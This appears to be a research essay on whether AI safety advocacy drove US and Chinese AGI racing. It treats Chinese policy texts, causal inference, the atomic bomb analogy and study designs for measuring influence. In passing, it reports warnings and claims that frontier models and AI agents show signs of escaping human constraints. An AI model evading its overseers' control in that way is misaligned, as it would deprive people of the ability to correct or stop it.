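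Their best evidence is how China has spent its money. Transformer notes that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state programme to build AGI the American way would need. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while American companies were spending hundreds of billions on data centres. After meetings in China in 2024, the physicist Steve Hsu, who has long rated Chinese science highly, reported finding no interest in an arms race. According to a summary reprinted by Obsolete, people he met were confident that China could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough.

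Hannas and Chang disagree, and told Kuo that both countries have the same end goal. The Jamestown Foundation goes further and argues that AGI is at the centre of Beijing's strategy. Part of its case is that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". This is a poor argument, because the same could be said of almost any ambitious speech about AI. Its point that Beijing has combined AGI with diffusion is better. A government can put AI in factories and fund AGI research at the same time, so evidence of the first doesn't rule out the second. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* is more cautious than either. It takes Chinese work on broadly capable AI seriously but doesn't treat human-level AGI as especially probable.

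The two camps could make progress by agreeing on what spending to look at. A shortage of giant data centres is strong evidence against an American-style race, but much weaker evidence against a programme led by people like Zhu, who don't think giant data centres are the way to AGI. The budgets of the institutes working on robots and brain science would be a fairer test of such a programme, especially if the state protected them while cutting other research.

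On the public evidence, the Chinese state has a real interest in general AI as one of several large technological bets, but there is little evidence that it is racing to build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also conclude that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that people associated with the United States constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing, and they warn that China may start racing if the story takes hold.

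Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who calls himself an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. He thinks they expect to follow close behind the American laboratories and use the laboratories' work on alignment and security. Helberg's claim that "China is racing towards AGI" would be easier to defend if he had meant only some Chinese companies.

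### Autumn 2026

In September 2026 several American AI executives warned that their systems might escape human control, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing development worldwide with China's cooperation. The warnings reached Chinese readers quickly. A translation by Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, provides an example. Axios reported on 8 September that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. By the morning of 10 September, Guangming Online, a state news site, was carrying a *Global Times* report on the Axios story.

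The Chinese government refused to slow down, but it didn't deny that AI was dangerous. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Channing Lee, 2026) records that the foreign ministry dismissed the idea of slowing down as "fearmongering" and that state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Beijing released an updated AI risk framework at about the same time (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). Policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). On a visit to Washington later that month, Xi said that AI must stay under human control.

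Officials who call for "human control" of AI may sincerely do so out of fear that chatbots will spread dissent rather than fear of a rogue superintelligence. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes an essay in which the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that doomsday warnings feel remote and Western to many people in China, where the government might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down and arresting those responsible.

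When President Trump ordered US agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", Chinese commentators looked for a strategy behind the name. In *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”*, an article published on 15 October, Mei (2026) defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human ability across a wide range of cognitive fields, and objects that today's models are still far from it. Mei argues that the new name lets Washington treat the dangers as a future problem, which protects the industry from regulation now. Mei also sees the order as a sign that the United States is turning AI from a commercial contest into a national strategic project. In a note at the top, the editor concludes that the initiative will belong to whichever power first turns its lead in AI into national strength. This conclusion is close to the American argument for racing and came in direct response to an American decision, but neither the commentator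 nor the editor has power over policy.

The most striking text of the season came from a more authoritative source, the party's theory journal *Qiushi*, which published an essay on the global governance of AI on 16 November. In one sentence of the essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The editors evidently stood by it, since a shorter version that the journal's website ran eleven days later, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), repeats the sentence word for word.

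The essay uses neither the Chinese term for AGI nor the one for superintelligence, so a search for those terms would miss it. Its term for an intelligence explosion, 智能爆发, is a less reliable sign of AI safety ideas than the English phrase, because 爆发 can also mean a burst or an outbreak, and some Chinese readers understood it that way. But the essay mentions sudden growth in intelligence, diverging goals and human survival in one sentence, so its writer had almost certainly encountered the safety community's argument, directly or through someone else.

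It is harder to say which version Qing Yuan had read. The *Global Times* report came two months earlier and could have supplied the idea of a threat to survival. The September risk framework is another possible source, and it is the first place to check for 智能爆发, because an official journal is more likely to draw on an official document than on a newspaper's account of an American website. Reports of AI agents breaking out of their restrictions in 2026 may explain the remark about slipping constraints.

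That one sentence appears in a long essay mostly about other things, including deepfakes, attacks on power grids, poor countries' lack of computing power, and unnamed countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. Qing Yuan wants red lines and human control but doesn't propose slowing down. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The essay appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. Trump announced afterward that the two had agreed to work on "joint guardrails", so the journal may have been preparing its readers for talks.

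### Whether risk has travelled further than dominance

Published high-level Chinese texts now include the safety community's fear of losing control of AI, but not its idea that the first to build superintelligence could dominate everyone else permanently. Obsolete quotes Sheehan's judgement that a July 2024 party document was the clearest sign yet that concern about AI safety had reached the top leadership. The 2017 plan and Xi's speeches do talk about seizing the initiative and leaping ahead, but Chinese leaders use this language for many technologies, and it doesn't presuppose an intelligence explosion.

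A plausible reason for the difference is that the argument for lasting dominance depends on superintelligence, which Chinese companies and officials seem to take less seriously than AGI. A government can worry about dangerous AI without believing in superintelligence or lasting dominance. Sheehan doubts the argument, and told Thompson that specialists in nuclear security find it hard to accept.

Public texts may exaggerate the gap, though. A government that hoped to dominate the world with AI would probably not say so in a party journal, and warning about shared dangers helps China's campaign for a leading role in global AI governance. China opened the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in 2026, and Qing Yuan calls it a major initiative. The lack of talk about dominance is therefore only weak evidence of private beliefs, and the government risks little by warning about survival.

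Expensive actions would be stronger evidence of what Chinese policymakers believe. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) addresses the same problem for climate change, another concern that they took up only gradually. China had selfish reasons to build solar panels, since it imports so much oil and gas. But it has also tried to move away from coal, which it has in abundance, and Chan concludes that its policymakers sincerely believe in climate change. The equivalent for AI would be holding back a profitable Chinese model because it might escape control, even though no foreign government had asked for this and the model posed no political threat to the party.

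## Why a traced link does not prove a cause

Qing Yuan had almost certainly come across the AI safety community's argument about human survival before writing for *Qiushi*, but China's government might be doing the same things even if nobody had made that argument. Emails, footnotes and calendars can show that an idea reached somebody. The causal question is how much more likely a decision became, or how much earlier it came, because people spread the idea.

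How much a text mattered depends on which alternative history one imagines. If only *Situational Awareness* had never been written, Washington in 2024 would still have had ChatGPT, Bostrom's readers and company executives talking about AGI. But OpenAI might not exist if the safety community had written nothing since 2000. It can therefore be true both that an essay hardly mattered and that the community behind it mattered enormously.

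### A programme that comes 18 months early

Suppose advocates persuade a government to start an AGI programme in January 2027. Without them, the government would have watched AI systems improve and started the same programme in July 2028.

| Question | With advocacy | Without advocacy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a programme at the end of 2027? | Yes | No | Advocacy was decisive |
| Is there a programme at the end of 2028? | Yes | Yes | None |
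| How long has it run by the end of 2030? | 48 months | 30 months | 18 months |

"Did advocacy cause the programme?" could mean any of these questions, so two people who agree on every date can still disagree about the answer if one is thinking of 2027 and the other of 2028. It is more useful to say that advocacy brought the programme forward by 18 months, and then ask whether that matters. It could matter a great deal if a rival country starts its own programme in response or if safety researchers needed the time, but it may matter very little if the programme spends its first two years hiring staff.

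In a real case, nobody knows when a programme would have started without advocates, so we have to compare probabilities. Suppose a government without advocates has a 25% chance each year of starting a programme, and advocates raise that to 40%. The average wait falls from 4 years to 2.5, again a difference of 18 months. After two years, the chance that a programme exists is 64% with advocacy and 44% without. After ten years, the figures are 99% and 94%.

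If a programme exists after two years, the chance that it wouldn't have existed without the advocates is a bit under one in three (the 20-point difference divided by 64). After ten years, the chance is about one in 20. This assumes that advocacy never discourages a government from pursuing AGI, which is far from certain, because the advocates warn that AGI could kill everyone.

### Patterns that look like influence

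ChatGPT makes the advocates' influence on officials especially hard to measure. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) recounts how talk of superintelligence reached Rishi Sunak, congressional hearings and the UN Security Council within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Safety advocates also had a much larger audience in those months. They may have persuaded the officials, or ChatGPT may have both alarmed the officials and led journalists to ask the advocates for comment.

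A small example shows how such a common cause can mislead. Imagine 100 officials, half of whom find ChatGPT astonishing. In that half, 80% worry about AGI and 80% read some safety writing. In the other half, both figures are 20%. Reading changes nobody's mind, so within each half readers are no more likely to worry than non-readers. Across the whole group, though, 34 of the 50 readers worry, compared with 16 of the 50 non-readers. A researcher who didn't know which officials ChatGPT had astonished would conclude that reading roughly doubles the chance of worrying.

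People also choose whom to listen to. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? If Joey's friend Ian jumps too, Joey may have inspired him. Or they may have become friends because they both love roller coasters, and people who love roller coasters may also like jumping off bridges. Or they may both have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940 and jumped because it was collapsing.

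The roller-coaster case is the hardest because nobody has measured the taste for thrills behind both the friendship and the jumping. What Joey did yesterday is a clue to his taste for thrills and, since friends tend to share that taste, to Ian's. Joey's behaviour therefore helps predict what Ian will do today, even if Joey has no influence on him. Shalizi and Thomas prove that data on who knows whom and who did what can't distinguish a shared taste from real influence unless the researcher adds strong assumptions or measures the hidden trait.

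In AI policy, the hidden trait might be a willingness to take strange arguments about the future seriously. Shane Legg already had this trait when he spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010, so a researcher who knew only that he attended and then co-founded DeepMind would overestimate the summit's influence.

One proposed solution, which relies on one-sided ties, can show influence where there is none. If an official reads a blogger who has never heard of the official, and the official's views follow the blogger's but not the other way round, the blogger seems to be the influence. But Shalizi and Thomas found the same lopsided pattern in a simulated network where nobody influenced anybody. In that network, people with identical traits had a 50% chance of being potential friends, and people at opposite extremes had less than a 5% chance.

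Measuring more traits helps, but a study of how people took up an online service used 46 characteristics and could still have missed the one that mattered. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), which discusses that study, concludes that controlling for every source of similarity between people is generally impossible without very rich and expensive data, and nobody has such data on the members of the National Security Council.

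It is also hard to identify a cause when several were each enough to produce the outcome. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Eric Schmidt's national commission had called for a fivefold increase in such spending. Palantir and Scale AI were pressing for more money and winning contracts. China had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI. If any one of these was enough to produce the increase, the budget would have grown even if one of them had been absent. By the usual test of whether the outcome would have happened otherwise, none of the three would then count as a cause.

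The test works properly only if the researcher removes the causes together as well as one at a time. The Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing credit fairly, would give each of the three causes a third of the credit, but the researcher can't use it to tell what would have happened if Palantir had kept quiet.

Officials also find reasons for decisions they have already made. President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that the president had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung American AI companies". R1 can hardly have been the reason for the revocation, so the remark is good evidence only of which argument Sacks expected to work in 2025.

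Secrecy biases comparisons between possible causes, because some leave more public traces than others. A famous essay has a publication date and thousands of readers who will talk about it, while a classified briefing may leave no public trace for decades. If both reached the same official, a researcher working from public sources will tend to credit the essay.

### The Einstein-Szilárd letter

The archives on the atomic bomb have been open long enough to show how much difference secret records can make. In the famous version of the story, the influence of one letter looks unusually clear. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the refugee physicist Leo Szilárd, wrote to President Roosevelt that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that Germany seemed to be supporting the research. According to the US Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*, the economist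 Alexander Sachs took the letter to Roosevelt on 11 October and had won him over by breakfast the next day. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium that month.

Very little followed. Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) describes a badly run committee with few resources, and puts American spending at about $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the last three. By early 1941, the committee had concluded that atomic bombs were feasible in theory but unlikely any time soon, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014).

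The push behind the American bomb effort came from Britain. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235 rather than the tons previously assumed. A British committee codenamed MAUD took up the work and estimated in a July 1941 report that ten kilograms would be enough, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that the first could be ready in about two years. The official history on Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* credits the report with helping the American effort "turn the corner". Vannevar Bush, who directed much of America's wartime research, took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible, but only on research and development.

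Wellerstein thinks the bomb might well have arrived at about the same time without Einstein's letter. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, something like the committee might have started anyway, and it isn't clear that the Manhattan Project needed the committee. The Nuclear Museum has "no doubt" that the letter was vital, but writes elsewhere on its website that the United States took charge only after the MAUD report. Ord gives Szilárd the largest role in getting the American government involved. That is compatible with Wellerstein's view, because getting a government involved is different from getting it to build a bomb.

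An individual's influence is even harder to measure. According to Ord, Lyman Briggs, the head of the American committee, filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists, until the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had answered. Szilárd later joked that Congress should create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one. But according to the official history, Bush received a draft in July and started work immediately, weeks before Oliphant arrived. If so, Oliphant probably saved less time than Szilárd suggested.

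The atomic bomb case has every obstacle found in the AI case. The discovery of fission in December 1938 was a common cause that alarmed Szilárd in New York and prompted Frisch and Peierls to start their calculations in Birmingham. All three were refugees with the same reason to fear a German bomb. The attack on Pearl Harbor came between Bush's written report to Roosevelt in November 1941 and the president's approval the following January, so the war may explain the approval as well as the physics does. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* reproduces the handwritten reply in which Roosevelt told Bush to keep the report "in your own safe".

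The records that did become public in 1945 were misleading about the bomb's origins. According to Wellerstein, the US government slipped copies of Einstein's letter into early copies of the Smyth Report, its official account of the project. Einstein was a known pacifist and a widely admired scientist, so his support made building the bomb look justified. Britain "remained invisible" in the same report, according to *Crucial?* (Lee, 2022). Anyone tracing the bomb's origins from published documents that autumn would have found the letter and missed MAUD.

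National pride affected the later accounts as well. Lee quotes an official American history that rated Britain's technical contribution "practically nil", while the British claimed to have invented the bomb. Lee rejects both extremes and concludes that the United States would have beaten Germany to the bomb with or without British support. Germany never came close, so the United States could still have done so after a long delay. Wellerstein thinks that if the American programme had stayed as it was in early 1941, there would probably have been no bomb by August 1945. A bomb finished 18 months later would have been ready in early 1947, very likely after the war was over.

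The comparison suggests looking for AI's equivalent of the MAUD report, a document from which officials learned what the technology would take to build and roughly when it could be built. The 2020 scaling laws paper that impressed Ben Buchanan fits that description better than Bostrom's *Superintelligence* does, but one historical case is weak evidence that the pattern will repeat.

### Four explanations of the American race

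People who study the American race to AGI mostly blame one of four things: safety advocates, company lobbying, the progress of AI itself, or a rivalry with China that predates the race.

The case against the advocates depends on their independence from the AI companies. People expect a company to call its product revolutionary, so the claim is weak evidence when it comes from the company. The same claim is much more persuasive from people who have nothing to sell and fear the product. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that "nominally independent" voices with "lots of pull in Washington" gave the companies free publicity and led the White House to think language models were critical to the nation's survival.

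Marcus was writing in March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Dario Amodei had refused to let the military use his company's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in the loop, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned to OpenAI. *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (BB, 2026) quotes an essay by Casey Mock, who thought something like this was always going to happen after years of such warnings. Mock compared the situation to a six-year-old who sees a Happy Meal advertisement at every break.

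Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps in part" why Hegseth was so aggressive, and he has no testimony from Hegseth or anyone near him. A defence department might want a useful tool without having any theory about whether this is a turning point in history. Marcus also has a stake in the answer, because he has argued for years that AGI is not close, and if hype explains the race, officials should have listened to sceptics like him. AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected, so officials have better reasons to take it seriously than he allows.

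In "When the chips are down", the paper on which Liu based her Transformer article, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim blame the companies instead. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg jogged round Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government. In 2018 he told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors, and in August 2026, as Rendall and colleagues note, he was still calling for actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and brought it into every proposal, including one on copyright.

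Sceptics' best evidence is that companies draw opposite conclusions from the same race with China. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to keep America ahead, while Nvidia wants looser ones for the same stated reason. If a company's argument always favours its business, its business interests probably explain part of why it makes that argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) likewise argues that the case for dropping safety rules to beat China survives because it suits companies and politicians.

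Lobbying is easy to document, but it is much harder to show that it worked. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned of losing to China, and the House voted for the ban in 2025, but Congress did not enact it. An account that includes only the companies' victories will overstate their power. Ó hÉigeartaigh has spent much of his career studying catastrophic risk, and blaming the companies takes some of the blame off people he knows. It also takes some of the blame off Transformer's main funder.

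The third explanation is that politicians became interested by using the technology themselves, without anyone persuading them. Bostrom's book had been out for eight years when ChatGPT was released, and most politicians had shown little interest. The Trump administration's change of tone after Mythos fits the same pattern. This account appeals to the companies because it credits their products for the excitement, and to safety advocates because they can say that events proved them right.

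Progress in AI explains the timing better than the conclusions people drew. O'Shaughnessy saw the same chatbot as everyone else and decided that AI was one more step in a long digital transformation. China's planners mostly saw AI as a technology to use in factories. A chatbot's ability to write good essays doesn't show that the first country to build a better one will dominate the world, so anyone who came to believe that must also have relied on another premise.

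The premise of the US race with China in AI may simply have been that China is a rival and must not win at anything important. American alarm about Chinese AI dates from 2017, when few officials were discussing AGI. Transformer quotes a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, by the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, that compared the contest with the space race. Phenomenal World (2025) describes a consensus in which national security took "unimpeachable priority" over selling key technology to rivals. On this view, the United States would have raced China in AI even if Good and Bostrom had never written about it, much as it has competed over quantum computing.

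Former officials have reason to like that account, because it makes their decisions look like ordinary statecraft rather than science fiction. But it doesn't easily explain what happened next. Phenomenal World reports that the consensus was breaking down by October 2025, as American technology companies looked abroad for profits and the Trump administration made exporting American AI a priority. The rivalry had not gone away, and whoever interprets a rivalry for the government still has a good deal of influence over how the government responds.

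### Where the explanations overlap

More than one of the four explanations can be true at once, so they are not rivals in the strict sense that process tracing requires. Amodei lobbies for chip controls as the head of a company, but he was discussing the dangers of machine intelligence in 2015, so his advocacy counts as both industry lobbying and the spread of safety ideas. Aschenbrenner has been a safety researcher, an advocate of beating China and an investor. Anyone who divides 100% of the credit among the explanations has to assign each of these people to one explanation or split their influence between several.

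The shares also needn't add up to 100% mathematically. Suppose a government would have started its programme only if it had both seen impressive AI and heard that the winner takes everything. Removing either cause would have prevented the programme, so the usual test makes each fully responsible, for a total of 200%. In the Pentagon example, any one cause would have been enough, so removing just one would have changed nothing and the total was zero.

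Safety ideas also influenced visible progress, since the fear that a single owner would control AGI shaped the company that built ChatGPT. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a world in which Yudkowsky never talked to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and nobody outside science fiction took AGI seriously. In that world, people learn about language models in 2025.

The scenario is invented, and its author is wary of relying on it heavily. But if it is even roughly right, ChatGPT is partly an effect of safety ideas as well as a competing explanation for officials' concern. A researcher who subtracts everything due to ChatGPT will then also subtract some of the advocates' influence, while one who doesn't will credit the advocates with whatever ChatGPT would have done without them. The right figure depends on whether the imagined alternative is a world without the advocates' lobbying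 or a world without their ideas.

### Whether the influence did harm

Even a solid finding that safety ideas influenced governments would not show whether the influence made things worse, because the same ideas also helped produce institutions meant to reduce the danger. O'Shaughnessy connects talk of superintelligence with the British summit on AI safety, and O'Sullivan connects it with government taskforces on advanced AI. Britain turned its own taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The post about the quiet timeline makes a similar point against blaming Yudkowsky and the effective altruists for speeding up AI, since the companies they influenced also began with a concern for safety that other founders might not have had.

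Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would have been 10% if nobody had spread AI safety concepts. Spreading them encourages a race, which raises the chance to 13%, but it also leads to testing and regulation. If testing and regulation cut that risk by 30%, to about 9%, spreading the concepts did good on balance. If they cut it by only 15%, to about 11%, it did harm. A researcher who works backwards from the call for an AGI Manhattan Project will find only the harmful effect, because the search began with a bad outcome, while one who starts from the AI Safety Institute will find only the helpful effect.

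Faster development does not always mean more danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies competing to build AGI. In their model, giving each company more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. A study showing that advocacy attracted investment and sped up AGI would therefore still need to establish whether the market was above or below that size before concluding that the advocacy increased the risk.

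People also disagree about what counts as harm. Safety advocates would probably list the voluntary commitments the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023 among their successes. O'Shaughnessy would count the same influence as harmful. He points out that the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, much as OpenAI had lobbied for, and largely freed the companies from responsibility for the systems they were already selling.

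The atomic scientists' record is similarly mixed. Szilárd, who pressed for an American bomb, also persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his results on graphite. Ord thinks this probably left the German programme dependent on heavy water, which was scarce and vulnerable. Soviet physicists did publish good measurements of graphite, but the Germans seem not to have noticed. American work on the bomb also slightly encouraged the German programme. Ord concludes that the scientists had some notable successes but didn't obviously do good overall.

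After the war, Einstein said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing." Ord considers racing Germany a reasonable choice given what the scientists knew at the time. That is relevant to whether they deserve blame, but it doesn't establish what effect the letter had. If Wellerstein is right, the letter Einstein regretted changed very little.

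## Study designs that could estimate an effect

Ideas about AGI are still reaching new officials, so researchers could use a lottery to choose who hears them first. The choice wouldn't depend on who found ChatGPT astonishing or who likes strange arguments, so later differences between officials who heard the ideas first and those who didn't would probably be due to the ideas. Where a lottery is impossible, as with Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt, researchers have to find a comparison in past events, which requires stronger assumptions.

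The table ranks five designs by how much they could show about governments.

| Design | Comparison | Assumption | Likeliest failure | Links it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised briefings | Officials who get an invitation by lot and those who don't | The second group doesn't hear the same things from colleagues | Too few officials | Exposure, adoption and effect |
| Courses with limited places | The same people before and after the course | People don't get a place just as their views are changing | The already persuaded apply first | Adoption and effect |
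| Framing experiments | People who read different wordings | Survey answers resemble the views people act on | The change never reaches a decision | Adoption, as stated views |
| Staff movements | Offices that hire someone who holds the idea and offices that don't | Both would otherwise have changed equally | Interested offices hire interested people | Adoption, sometimes effect |
| Publication dates | The days before and after a text appears | Nothing else relevant happened | A model release in the same weeks | Exposure and adoption, and effect for investors |

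### A lottery among Brazilian mayors

In late 2016, a national association of Brazilian municipalities held a training convention for mayors about to start their terms. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors who were coming and invited them to an extra 45-minute session, where a local instructor explained that letters reminding people to pay their taxes had worked in several trials. The other 937 mayors weren't invited. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which towns were in which group phoned officials to ask whether they sent such letters.

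About 38% of the invited mayors attended, and under 1% of the others. Comparing those who attended with those who stayed away would have been misleading, because younger and better educated mayors were more likely to go. Hjort and colleagues instead compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't, and scaled up the difference:

effect of attending = difference in adoption between the groups / difference in attendance between the groups

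Among uninvited towns, 32% used the letters, and attending the session raised use by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. That implies a gap of only about 4 points between all invited and all uninvited towns. The standard error of the 10.3-point estimate was 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 21. The session probably increased use of the letters, but possibly by far less than 10.3 points. Beliefs about the letters also became more accurate among the mayors who attended and their tax officials, so the experiment covers all three links from exposure to effect.

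A separate experiment measured how much officials change their beliefs in response to research. On average, they moved their estimates about 37% of the way towards a study's result, and about a quarter didn't change their estimates at all.

### Briefings on AGI

Unlike an AGI programme, tax reminders are cheap, uncontroversial and something a mayor can adopt alone. Hjort and colleagues warn that changing beliefs may not change policy as readily when the policy is expensive or politically sensitive. They also can't rule out that recommending the policy without the research would have worked just as well, though this matters less for AGI, where the question is whether hearing the idea changed decisions at all.

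A bigger problem is that there are few national politicians. Suppose researchers invite half of the 535 members of Congress to a briefing, 38% of those attend, and 10% of offices would back a bill on AGI without it. The estimated effect of attending would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so an effect as large as Brazil's could easily be due to chance. Uninvited offices would also hear about the briefing from invited ones, which would shrink the measured difference. American state legislatures would be a better place to try because they have over 7,000 members in total.

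Researchers have already run trials with American legislators on other subjects. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes one that linked researchers with congressional offices and looked for the researchers' evidence in legislation. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) describes another, with state legislators, that measured the use of research in their public statements.

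Officials already attend AGI briefings, but nobody assigns places at random. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) records a forum on AGI held in the US Capitol in September 2025 in partnership with the Future of Life Institute. If such an event had more applicants than seats, the organisers could allocate the seats by lottery and follow both the applicants who got a seat and those who did not.

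Such an experiment could itself be an attention hazard. If Hjort and colleagues had been too persuasive, some Brazilians would have received unnecessary letters about tax, whereas a persuasive briefing on AGI might lead a legislator to conclude that the country has to get it first. Randomly choosing which officials attend a briefing that will happen anyway adds little danger, because the same number of officials hear it. Organising new briefings for research is harder to defend, because the most informative participants would be officials who know almost nothing about AGI, perhaps in a country without AI companies, and a briefing would redirect their attention the most. In Washington in late 2026, nearly everyone has already heard of AGI, so an experiment there would be much less dangerous but also much less likely to teach researchers anything.

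### An economics course for judges

Past events sometimes come close to a lottery. Between 1976 and 1999, almost half of American federal judges took an intensive economics course at the Manne Economics Institute. The institute admitted judges first come, first served and often had too many applicants, so getting a place in a given year was partly luck. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) compares the same judges before and after the course, using all published opinions of the federal appeals courts and a million district court sentencing decisions.

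Ash and colleagues found that after the course, judges used more economics language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed longer criminal sentences. The language is evidence that judges adopted the course's ideas, and the rulings and sentences are evidence that those ideas affected their decisions. This is probably the closest precedent for the AGI question, because the course taught a movement's way of thinking rather than a single policy.

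Some judges may have applied because they were already becoming more receptive to economics, but the results held up when Ash and colleagues controlled for characteristics that predicted when a judge would attend. Such controls wouldn't be enough in a study of AGI fellows if the programme chose them for their interest in AI. Judges are also unusually easy to study because each one signs many decisions. A national security official might contribute to only one major decision about AGI in a career, without signing it.

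### Framing experiments

In a framing experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions of the same subject, then compare their answers. Readers can't choose which version they get, and the experiment is much cheaper than briefing officials.

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of AGI timelines in this way, in a survey of 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth read no forecast. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reading a forecast raised concern about unemployment but didn't change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or retraining. When the dates were considered separately, though, only the 2060 forecast clearly raised concern. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About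 Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that the later date may have seemed more credible. If so, the result could be out of date, because short timelines look much more plausible after the progress of 2026.

Warnings of catastrophe change some beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the effect wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

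Support for policy seems harder to move. In message tests with 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising people in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who see AI as a high risk are more supportive of regulation. But Menon and Zhang raised concern without changing support for policies, so frightening people may not make them support regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for oversight persists across several framings of the question, but the institute campaigns for oversight and so has a reason to want that result.

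Very few experiments vary whether participants encounter talk of an AI race. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* includes one from 2019, before most Americans had used a chatbot, and concludes that anyone who warns of an arms race has to explain the policy trade-offs. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people from a LessWrong chat group estimated the chances of cooperation between the United States and China, about half of them after imagining a Chinese breakthrough in AI. If such estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, two groups of 21 would have to differ by about 15 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

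*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which pairs of players raced to develop an imaginary AI, choosing repeatedly between a safe method and a faster, unsafe one. The maximum risk from unsafe choices was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and the planned comparison found no clear difference between the groups. Players seemed to respond more to their opponents and to the fear of falling behind. If officials are similar, news of a rival's progress will influence them more than a warning will. But the experimenters varied only the risk, not who fell behind, so the evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker than if players had been randomly assigned to fall behind.

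A behavioral outcome is more convincing than a stated opinion. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and jobs, and recorded whether they signed petitions on Change.org. Signing a petition takes little effort, but it is closer to political action than a rating on a survey scale.

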